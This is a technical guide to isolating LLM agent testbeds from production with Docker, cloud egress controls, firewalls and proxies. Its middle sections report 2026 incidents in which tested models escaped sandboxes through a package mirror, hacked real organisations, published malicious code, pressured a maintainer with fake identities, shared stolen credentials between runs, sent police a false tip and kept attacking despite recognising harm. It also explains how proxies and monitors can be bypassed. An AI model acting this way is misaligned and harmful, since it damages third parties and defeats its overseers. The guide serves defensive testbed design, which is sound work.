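# Isolating LLM Agent Testbeds from Production: Local Docker Networks and Cloud Projects with Egress Control

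## Agents, testbeds and the ways a test can reach production

A testbed for AI agents is a set of machines, networks, data and services in which an agent can act without touching live systems. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools, such as a command shell, a browser or a programming interface (API), over many steps. Developers want to watch an agent act before they trust it with customers, but those actions also make the test risky. For example, an agent that can issue refunds could issue one by mistake. Production means any live system with real users, data or money, including both the tester's own database and other people's websites.

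Testers usually build a testbed either on their own machine or in a separate cloud project. On their own machine, they run everything with Docker, a widely used program for packaging and running software in isolation. A cloud project is a cloud provider's unit for grouping resources, permissions and billing, and testers restrict its egress, the traffic that leaves it. Either kind of testbed can also include mocks, which answer like a real service but have no real effect.

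As an example, a small online shop might use a refund agent that reads a support mailbox, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds through a payment API and sends email. The agent also occasionally installs a Python package, such as one for reading a receipt in an odd file format.

### From a tool call to its effect

A model only produces output, and another program has to turn that output into an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence for Claude models. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and inputs. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The program sends the model this message and the list of tools. The model returns a structured request that names the tool `issue_refund` and gives an order number and an amount of $40. Money moves only when the program reads the request and runs the shop's own refund code, which calls the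 payment API. The program then sends the API's response to the model, together with the conversation so far, and the cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool requests.

The model receives only the tool's description and result, not the code that issues the refund. A tester can therefore put a mock behind `issue_refund` without changing anything on the model's side.

The program that runs this loop is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which sets tasks, records steps and grades results. People use these terms loosely enough that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify them. The distinction seldom matters for isolation, so "harness" can cover both, meaning the program that calls the model, passes on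 its tool calls and records what comes back.

Anthropic also makes an important distinction between the transcript of a run and its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, an agent could end a transcript with "I have refunded your $40" after a real refund, a mocked one or none at all.

### The harness outside the sandbox, or the agent inside it

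An agent's shell commands and code normally run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox, and its location determines which connections the sandbox needs.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs its harness outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect calls the model, sends commands into the sandbox and collects the output. The sandbox never has to contact the model, so it can run without a network. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar split, with billing, audit logs and human approvals on the harness side and only narrow credentials in the sandbox. OpenAI treats running the harness and sandbox together as a convenience for prototypes.

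Many agents, though, such as the command-line coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, are finished programs that expect to run next to the files they work on. According to the documentation of Harbor, another evaluation framework, most agents are integrated by installing them inside the container. Such a program must call the model at every step, so one connection has to stay open, but it need not reach the internet. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a small relay inside the sandbox, at an address that only processes in the sandbox can reach. The agent sends its model calls to the relay, and Inspect makes the real calls from outside. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a comparable setup, in which the container has no network, only a single channel to a program on the host. That program can add the API key to outgoing requests, so the key never has to enter the sandbox.

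Without such a relay, the key has to be kept where the agent's code runs. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, lists this among the drawbacks of the inside layout. Chase credits Nuno Campos of Witan Labs with pointing out another, that no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If the agent's web-search tool can reach the internet, so can any code the model writes. Keeping the harness outside a remote sandbox adds a network delay to each command.

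Anthropic's hosted agent service first ran everything in one container, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. If the container failed, the whole session was lost, and model-written code ran beside credentials. Moving the harness out of the container cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer waited for a container they might not need. A tester whose every run needs a sandbox shouldn't expect that gain, but the security argument for keeping model-written code away from credentials applies better to testing.

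A sandbox may still need a network connection when the harness runs outside it. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a setup in which OpenAI hosts the harness, while the commands may run on the customer's laptop or in a Docker container. The customer's environment then has to connect to OpenAI's session to receive the commands.

In the outside layout, provisioning a sandbox does not move all tool code into it. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that custom tools run in the evaluation process, except for any work they explicitly send to the sandbox. If the shop wrote the refund agent's `issue_refund` and `send_email` tools as ordinary functions, both run with the harness's network access, however tightly the tester has sealed the container. Tools that the model's provider runs, such as web search, also bypass the sandbox's network rules. For agents inside a sandbox, UK AISI's bridge blocks those tools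 unless the tester allows them.

### Machines and networks, briefly

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. The shop could run its database in one container and the agent's shell in another on the same laptop. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a Linux VM can run on a Windows laptop. A microVM is a stripped-down VM. Firecracker, a microVM system, can start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic.

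Containers are light because they share the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can let code in the container reach the host. A VM puts simulated hardware between the code and the host, which is generally a stronger boundary, though Anthropic cautions that a VM is only as good as the software that simulates the hardware.

Suppose the refund agent installs a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The installer has only the name pypi.org, so it uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection point on a network. The agent's container might have 172.18.0.5, a private address that can't be used on the public internet. The container's routes are the rules that determine where it sends traffic for a given address. Traffic to the database at 172.18.0.3, which is on the same network, goes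 direct. All other traffic goes to the gateway at 172.18.0.1, a machine that forwards it onward.

Because the container's address is private, the host substitutes its own address in outgoing traffic and passes the replies back to the container. This is network address translation (NAT), which Docker calls masquerading. At the destination, a port number selects the program that should receive the traffic. Secure web traffic uses port 443, for example, and a PostgreSQL database uses 5432. The container can also use a forward proxy, a server that makes requests on its behalf. It then needs a route only to the proxy, which can log or refuse each request.

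Docker's *Networking overview* states that containers can make outgoing connections by default, and that a container on the default network has internet access if its host does. Outsiders can't connect to a container's ports until someone publishes them, but this blocks only incoming traffic. When Inspect generates its own Docker configuration, it turns the network off. If a tester supplies a custom configuration instead, the container has outbound internet access unless the tester turns it off, as UK AISI notes.

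### Five ways to production

The most obvious way for a test to reach production is through a network route. If the agent's container can open a connection to the live payment API, or to any public address, only the agent's choices prevent it from doing so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports runs that reached real organisations over internet access the testers did not know was open. Anthropic later added a fourth incident.

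A testbed with no direct route to production can still reach it through a shared service. For example, a tester might block the internet but permit the company's mail server because the agent has to send email, and that server delivers to anyone in the world. This is a transitive path, a route out through a permitted service that has wider access of its own. Web search that runs on the model provider's machines and a test database that copies its changes to a live one are also transitive paths.

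A test can also reach production through credentials, because a password or key gives whoever uses it the owner's authority, wherever they use it. If a payment company handles test and live requests at the same address, the key alone determines whether real money moves, and filtering traffic by destination can't separate the two. Keys can also be available in places where nobody deliberately put them. For example, cloud machines often have a metadata service, an internal address that returns the machine's settings and, in many setups, its credentials.

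A test can reach production through shared storage without using a network. Testers often mount a folder, which makes files on the host visible inside the sandbox. Anthropic lists secrets commonly found in such folders, including cloud access keys and database passwords, and points out that read-only access is enough to expose them. With write access, the agent can also pass data to production systems that read the folder. For example, if the refund agent saves a file of approved refunds to a folder that a live payment job reads every night, the test reaches production when that job runs, even if the test ended hours earlier.

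The last way a test can reach production is through the host machine. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, provisional guidance from its software operations staff, notes that an engineer's machine usually has cloud credentials, remote-login keys and access to infrastructure that can affect production. An agent that escapes its container, or never ran in one, can use all of these.

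UK AISI's protocol classifies isolation by the tools a model may use, the host and the network. This works well for deciding how strong a sandbox should be. For finding leaks, it seems worth listing credentials and storage separately, because a tester can isolate the host and network correctly and still mount a folder containing live keys.

### Why a staging environment may not be enough

Most software teams already have something that looks like a testbed: a staging environment, which is a near-copy of production where they rehearse releases. For an online shop, the staging configuration connects the website to a test database and a test payment account. The website connects to nothing else because nobody wrote code to make it do so, and often no other barrier prevents it. The staging machines may have full internet access, share a mail server with production and hold a forgotten live key,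 yet years can pass without an accident.

A test setup that is safe for conventional software may not be safe for an agent. Anthropic contrasts software that follows predetermined paths with agents, which generate their actions as they go and are influenced by whatever they read. An agent reading a support mailbox, for example, may encounter instructions a stranger has written for it, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent can also reach production without being attacked. If it has a shell and can't connect to the test database, it may search configuration files for another address and find the live one. UK AISI also says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need or how capable it will be.

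Some staging environments block outbound traffic by default and keep their credentials separate, which makes them a good base for a testbed. The others first need an audit of all five ways a test can reach production.

### The refund agent's operations and workload

The shop's agent performs five operations that reach beyond its own sandbox, and they differ a great deal in what a mistake would cost.

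| Operation | Effect on production | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the support mailbox | Marks messages as read; sends customers' words to the model provider | The marks, yes; the disclosure, no |
| Look up an order | None with a read-only account; possible changes with a writable one | Yes, given a recent backup; a leak of customer data, no |
| Issue a refund | Pays money to a customer | Not reliably; recovery may need the customer's cooperation |
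| Send an email | Puts a message in someone's inbox | No |
| Install a Python package | Downloads and may run a stranger's code | Inside the sandbox, yes, by deleting it; anything the code sent out, no |

Refunds and emails are the obvious actions to mock. The package is harder to classify because the agent may need it, and the danger depends on what else the sandbox can reach.

Running times and costs depend on volume. Suppose the shop wants 1,000 runs of 20 minutes, each with 2 virtual CPUs (the units in which cloud providers sell processing power), 4 GB of memory and 200 MB of downloads. That is about 333 hours of running time, 667 CPU-hours, 1,333 GB-hours of memory and 200 GB of downloads. One run at a time would take almost 14 days. A laptop with 16 GB of memory, some of it reserved for its own system, could handle perhaps three runs at once and finish in a little over four and a half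 days. Fifty at once would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, but would need 100 virtual CPUs and 200 GB of memory.

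## What a testbed must withstand: the failures of 2026

Between January and July 2026, agents being tested by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acted on real systems and real people. All three later published accounts of the incidents, and these accounts are a better guide to what a testbed must withstand than guesses about what an agent might do.

The agents got out in three ways. Some used a route that the testers believed they had closed but had misconfigured. Others used internet access that the testers had given them, but for something nobody had foreseen. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the barrier. Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A stronger sandbox, for example, would not have stopped Anthropic's agents, because they left by a route that was already open.

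### A route nobody knew was open

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied Anthropic with environments for capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online and neither company knew. Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between them.

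Anthropic began reviewing its runs only after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own on July 21. Of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, it found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents. In four of them, the model attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was online.

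The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the failure went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe.

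The isolation here was only assumed. Each company had an idea of what the other had set up, but nobody tested the isolation by trying to open a connection from inside. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. A small tester can make the same mistake even more easily, for instance by giving Inspect a custom Docker configuration and forgetting that this leaves outbound access on.

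The prompt probably made things worse, because a model that has been told it is offline can assume that any real website it finds is part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed what the models did.

### A closed sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI's containers had no direct route to the internet. Some tasks required software, so OpenAI let the agents install it from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of packages from public registries. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror to reach the internet. They then compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test.

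That activity began on July 8, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the problem on July 19, eleven days after the activity began and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Several warnings had come earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the mirror to exchange messages with other agents, and some internet access that should have been impossible. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had taken the mirror down, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took that mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, one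 day before the activity that led to Hugging Face.

OpenAI detected the problem more than once but had no rule requiring staff to stop the activity after an alert. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The mirror had two design weaknesses: it was a transitive path, and it served many runs at once, under a shared credential and with write access for agents. Agents in separate runs used it to pass each other notes, tools and stolen credentials. Later runs could start from what earlier runs had discovered, so testers could not treat the runs as independent trials.

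OpenAI has since removed the mirror from that environment. It plans to bar high-risk workloads from both direct and transitive internet access, run model-written code in VM-based sandboxes, and add two separate layers of network control that the workloads must not be able to alter. The shop hardly needs all of this for a refund agent. But a careful tester would set up a package mirror so that the agent could install its Python package, and would then need to check what the mirror itself can reach.

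### Internet access granted on purpose

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that its own models got online through a misconfiguration, whereas UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

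Even so, in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were out of scope, meaning that the test did not permit the action or its target. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

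All this took place between July 25 and July 28. On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut everything down within about an hour of the alert. This was by far the quickest response of the four failures, though the alert came from general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the evaluation.

UK AISI had allowed downloads over an open internet connection, which also let its agents post, upload and write to strangers. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer the institute's standard for cyber tests.

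Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006, or one in 23,500. These rates aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models, tasks and kinds of access, and many of Anthropic's runs may never have encountered the open route. The shop can't sensibly use either rate as an estimate for its own agent.

The fourth failure did not involve a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter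 personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police an invented account of having seen someone near the scene.

The tip, dated July 18, ended up as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic rates the cases of this kind it has found as minimal in impact and much less severe than the cyber incidents. That seems a fair rating of the outcome, but the outcome depended on a spam filter. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

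Here the testers relied on a list of forbidden actions, which works only if they think of every action that should be forbidden. Filtering by destination wouldn't have helped much either, since any site the agent may read can also contain a form. The refund agent's mail server has the same problem, because it delivers to any address.

### Operational failure or misaligned models?

When Anthropic first reported its incidents, it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers intend). It had a reasonable case, because it had told the models to attack, wrongly told them they were offline, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. One of the three models involved, an internal research model, also stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

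Anthropic had changed its mind by September 9, after its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. When the signs that the internet was real were clearer, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task, and they are willing to keep trying even when this could do harm.

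UK AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 would resume its attack. One clarification was that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

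An explicit prohibition reduced the attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25, a large effect for a few lines of text. Testers would normally put such a rule in the prompt instead of a summary. Anthropic saw a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the company-name incident, which attacked far less often once the transcript contained signs that nobody had authorised the attack. It is therefore well worth telling an agent what is out of bounds, but a failure rate of 3 in 25 is too high for a prohibition to replace a firewall.

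In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of eight models at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Newer Anthropic models did so less often, but they also showed more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this awareness explained the difference. The experiments cover only cybersecurity challenges and depend heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning.

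The dispute has limited importance for someone building a testbed, who usually can't retrain the model but can close its route out of it. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this can be true even if the models behaved badly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise states that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

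The misalignment reading has one practical consequence, which concerns monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A log of the connections the agent opened doesn't have this weakness.

### How far this applies to an ordinary automation

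In three of the four failures, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. They had also told the models to attack something. The refund agent differs in both respects. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its cyber incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the production harness and instructions of Codex, its coding agent, could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the baseline.

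The developers ran these tests themselves, with hindsight, and the shop can't assume the results apply to its own agent. If the shop writes its own harness, the agent won't have Codex's instructions. A filter designed to recognise cyberattacks is also unlikely to block a second refund of $40 or a polite email to the wrong customer. In this respect, the false police tip is the closest of the four to the shop's situation, because the model did harm with an ordinary web form that nobody had told it to leave alone.

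An episode from OpenAI's training runs also closely resembles office work. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, which made the task impossible. After a long search for another solution, the agent tried to get out of its isolated environment through the package mirror, and failed.

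Impossible tasks recur in these accounts. In OpenAI's cyber evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. At UK AISI, an error in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within the scope, although agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. Blocking traffic and replacing services with mocks is likely to create such tasks by accident. If the mock payment API returns an error for every order, the refund agent can't issue refunds. It may report the failure, as the shop would want, or look for another payment address.

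Run length also matters. Anthropic's incidents came from runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the improvised message board the longer they were allowed to work. A 20-minute refund run offers fewer opportunities. On balance, the shop has little reason to expect its agent to discover an unknown flaw in a mirror, and more reason to worry about an untested route and permissions broader than the task requires.

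### Requirements for a testbed

A testbed that would have held up in all four cases needs the following:

- The network blocks all outbound traffic except to listed destinations. The tester confirms this from inside the sandbox before the first run, and the prompt contains no untested claims about internet access.
- Every service that the agent can reach counts as part of the boundary. If the mail server or package mirror can reach the internet, the tester assumes that the agent can too.
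- More than one barrier separates the agent from production, and the agent can't alter any of them.
- Permissions cover operations as well as destinations, so that access for reading or downloading does not also allow the agent to submit, publish or send.
- No credential in the testbed works in production. Separate runs share no credentials and no storage that an agent can write to.
- Someone watches the runs as they happen and has the authority to stop them, and does so when an alert remains unexplained. The harness keeps its logs outside the sandbox, where they remain available for a later search.
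- Every task has a solution within its scope, and the prompt states that scope. The tester counts neither of these as a barrier.

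## Filtering outbound traffic: NAT, firewalls, name filters and proxies

Tools that limit where an agent's traffic goes differ in how much of a request they can inspect, and this limits the rules a tester can write. For example, a tool that inspects only addresses can't distinguish a request to issue a new refund from a request to look up an old one if both go to the same payment company.

### One request through each mechanism

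Suppose the refund agent's code checks an earlier refund by requesting `https://payments.example/refunds/381`. This takes four steps:

1. The code asks a DNS server for the address of payments.example and gets 203.0.113.20.
2. It opens a connection to that address on port 443.
3. It sets up encryption using TLS, the protocol that makes HTTPS secure. Its opening message normally gives the name payments.example in readable form, because one machine may host many sites.
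4. Inside the encrypted connection, it sends the path `/refunds/381`, an API key and the method GET, which means that it wants to read something. To issue a new refund, it would send the method POST and an amount to the same host.

NAT changes the sender's address and forwards the traffic to whatever destination the code chose. With NAT and no other rules, machines that have only private addresses can therefore reach the whole internet. Google Cloud's *Cloud NAT overview* describes a service that refuses connections started from outside but leaves outbound limits to separate firewall rules. On AWS, testers can't attach a security group (a basic firewall) to a NAT gateway, according to AWS's *NAT gateway basics*.

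A firewall on addresses and ports also works at step 2. It can permit 203.0.113.20 on port 443 and drop everything else, including connections that skipped the lookup. Its weakness is that services change their addresses and often share them. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes giving up on approving individual addresses, partly because the developer could not tell which domain each belonged to. An address rule also allows access to everything a service offers. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the engineer simedw, gives the example of a model provider's API, where one such rule permits every operation with any credential.

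A DNS filter works only at step 1. As AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* explains, it compares the name in a lookup with a list and ignores HTTPS and other kinds of traffic. It doesn't affect code that already has an address, because that code needs no lookup. The filter is still useful because code can send data out by putting it in the name it looks up, which then reaches whoever runs that domain's DNS server. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* warns that lookups through the cloud provider's own resolver, the server that answers them, don't pass through the network firewall, so even a strict firewall can leave a narrow leak.

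Some firewalls also read the name in step 3. *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* states that AWS's filter checks this name, not the address, so a client could give an allowed name while connecting somewhere else. AWS's firewall can now also check that DNS returned that address for that name.

With a forward proxy, the code first connects to the proxy and sends it a CONNECT request for payments.example on port 443. The proxy checks the name, looks up the address itself, connects and then passes encrypted data in both directions. Because the proxy does the lookup, it can also check the address. simedw's proxy refuses any name that resolves to a private or internal address, such as that of a cloud machine's metadata service. But a proxy that reads only the hostname can't distinguish GET requests from POST requests. Anthropic also cautions that code may be able to reach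 an unlisted host by giving the name of an allowed one, a technique called domain fronting.

A decrypting proxy ends the encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the payment company. It can read the path, method, key and content, so the tester can permit GET under `/refunds/` and refuse POST. AWS's *Securing Egress Architectures with Network Firewall Proxy* describes a managed version that applies rules before the DNS lookup, before the request goes to the destination and after the response arrives. The last set can refuse a response based on its type or size.

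### Which mechanism stops what

The table evaluates each mechanism separately, with the tightest allowlist it supports. The proxy columns assume that the sandbox has no other route out and no DNS server of its own.

| Request | NAT | Address and port firewall | DNS filter | Hostname-only proxy | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund lookup at an allowed host | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
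| Web page on an unlisted host | Allows | Blocks, unless the host shares an allowed address | Blocks the lookup | Blocks | Blocks |
| Direct connection to an unlisted address | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Lookup of an unlisted name | Allows | Blocks, except through a resolver it permits | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Upload to a stranger's account on an allowed host | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks, if a rule covers the method or account |
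| Package install from an allowed registry | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, or limits to chosen packages |

Uploads are the hardest to stop. Many companies keep files with the same cloud storage service, so a tester who allows the service to reach one folder of test data may also allow uploads to a stranger's folder. The storage provider knows who owns each folder, so it can tell the two apart without a proxy that decrypts the traffic. For private connections to its storage, AWS provides a policy that refuses every operation on storage outside the tester's organisation. If the provider has no such control, the tester can copy the test data into the sandbox before the run and leave the service off the allowlist.

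None of these mechanisms can show that a package is harmless. A decrypting proxy can limit the agent to approved packages, but a person still has to judge whether each one is safe.

For most testbeds, a sensible minimum is a firewall that lets the sandbox reach only a proxy, plus a hostname allowlist at the proxy. A separate DNS filter is needed if some program in the sandbox must look up names itself.

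### What makes an agent use the proxy

Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which holds the proxy's address, but they can ignore these variables. Anthropic says that curl, pip, npm and git use `HTTPS_PROXY`, but that the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores it by default. An agent with a shell can also change the variable or write a program that never reads it.

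Programs can avoid the proxy if the sandbox has any other route out. In simedw's setup, the network allows traffic from the sandbox to the proxy's address and port and drops everything else. The proxy variables only help ordinary programs find the proxy. If a program ignores them, its connection fails, which is inconvenient but safe. The rules also have to cover DNS, services on the host machine and IPv6, because firewall rules written for IPv4 don't apply to IPv6.

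The same is true in the cloud. AWS attaches its managed proxy to a NAT gateway, and traffic sent straight to the gateway bypasses the proxy's rules. Machines that use the proxy don't need a default route to the internet, so the tester can leave that route out.

INNOQ's developer enforced a proxy on a much smaller scale. The coding agents run in a VM on a Mac, the proxy runs on the Mac itself, and firewall rules inside the VM permit connections to the proxy, local Docker networks and DNS. To test the rules, the developer switched off the proxy variables and confirmed that direct internet access failed. The rules disappeared when the VM restarted, so the developer wrote a service that reloads them and shows a flashing warning if it can't. The developer also tried a stricter option, cutting off the whole network on failure, but the VM became unreachable.

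A flashing warning is fine when someone is watching the screen, but for the shop's 1,000 unattended runs, the harness should refuse to start if the rules are missing. Keeping the rules outside the VM would also be safer, since an agent that gains administrator rights there could remove them. INNOQ's developer warns about this and also intends to restrict DNS, which the current rules leave open.

Another approach redirects traffic to the proxy, so that programs need no proxy settings. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* does this for web traffic and adds rules on the host as a further barrier.

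A filter also has to cover the right processes. GitHub notes that the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent additional tools. A sandbox firewall would likewise not cover tools that run in the shop's harness.

### Writing the allowlist

The easiest way to write an allowlist is to start with an almost empty list, run the agent and read the log of refused connections. INNOQ's developer works like this and has ended up with 12 entries that rarely change. The list stays short partly because the agents don't search the web. A refused connection shows only that the agent tried to reach a host, so the tester should still check whether the task requires that host.

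The same entry can match different names in different products. In AWS's firewall, `example.com` matches only that name, and a leading dot adds all its subdomains. In GitHub Next's firewall, `example.com` also matches its subdomains. If the shop allowed its own domain in GitHub Next's firewall so that the agent could read product pages, the agent could also reach the subdomain where staff manage orders, unless the shop blocked it separately.

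An allowlist doesn't always block what it leaves out. One kind of AWS allowlist, which matches only the addresses that DNS returned for a name, permits the listed traffic but doesn't drop the rest. The tester needs to check what happens to traffic that no rule mentions, including traffic that isn't HTTP.

Ready-made allowlists tend to be broad. GitHub's recommended list for its cloud agent, which is on by default, includes common sources of operating-system packages and container images. That is reasonable for a coding agent but far more than a refund agent needs. An organisation's administrators can turn this list off, add shared entries and decide whether individual projects may add their own (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Someone other than the person trying to finish a test should probably approve additions.

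The list can also vary from run to run. simedw's proxy gives each run a short-lived token that determines which hosts the run may reach. The shop could use such tokens to allow access to the package source only in tests that involve an unusual receipt format.

### What decryption costs

To read HTTPS traffic, a proxy has to impersonate the site a program is connecting to. It signs its own certificates to do this, so every program in the sandbox has to trust its signing authority. Programs look for trusted certificates in different places, so simedw sets five environment variables to cover common languages and tools. If the tester misses one, some program will report a certificate error, and the agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That may not open a way out of the sandbox, but the same change can end up in code the agent writes.

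Some programs accept only a particular certificate and will reject the proxy's whatever the settings. The tester then has to let their traffic through unread or do without them. The proxy may also not support every version of HTTP. According to AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*, the preview version of its proxy supports only the older HTTP/1.1. simedw describes a streamed model response that broke off and left the agent's software waiting indefinitely. The team fixed this by making the proxy send an explicit error. A tester could easily blame such a stall on the agent.

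A decrypting proxy is also a valuable target for attackers. It holds the signing key, handles customers' messages and passwords in readable form, and may hold API keys. The agent must be able to connect to it, so a flaw in the proxy could expose all of this. INNOQ's developer decided against decryption because of the certificate work.

Filtering by hostname alone is becoming less reliable. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) define a standard way to encrypt the server name in step 3. They acknowledge that filters that depend on reading the name may stop working, and mention disabling the feature on managed machines or decrypting the traffic as possible responses. AWS notes that modern browsers increasingly use this encryption. The change mainly affects firewalls that inspect passing traffic. A forward proxy still receives a name in the CONNECT request, but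 it can't confirm that the encrypted connection is to that host and not another one run by the same provider.

Sending requests through a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests, is often a simpler way to control what they do than decrypting traffic. The shop's `issue_refund` tool can check the order number and the amount before it contacts anything. Decryption is worthwhile mainly when code written by the agent must connect directly to a shared host, and neither a tool nor the provider's own permissions can limit what the code does there.

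### Four ways to supply packages

Package installation is hard to isolate because the agent needs access to something outside. The most realistic choice is to allow the live registry, which for Python is PyPI. The agent can then install any package, including a malicious one. INNOQ's developer accepts this risk for Java and JavaScript packages. Registries also accept uploads, as Anthropic's incident with the malicious package showed. PyPI receives uploads at a separate subdomain, so an allowlist of exact names can omit it, but a rule allowing every subdomain of pypi.org would permit uploads.

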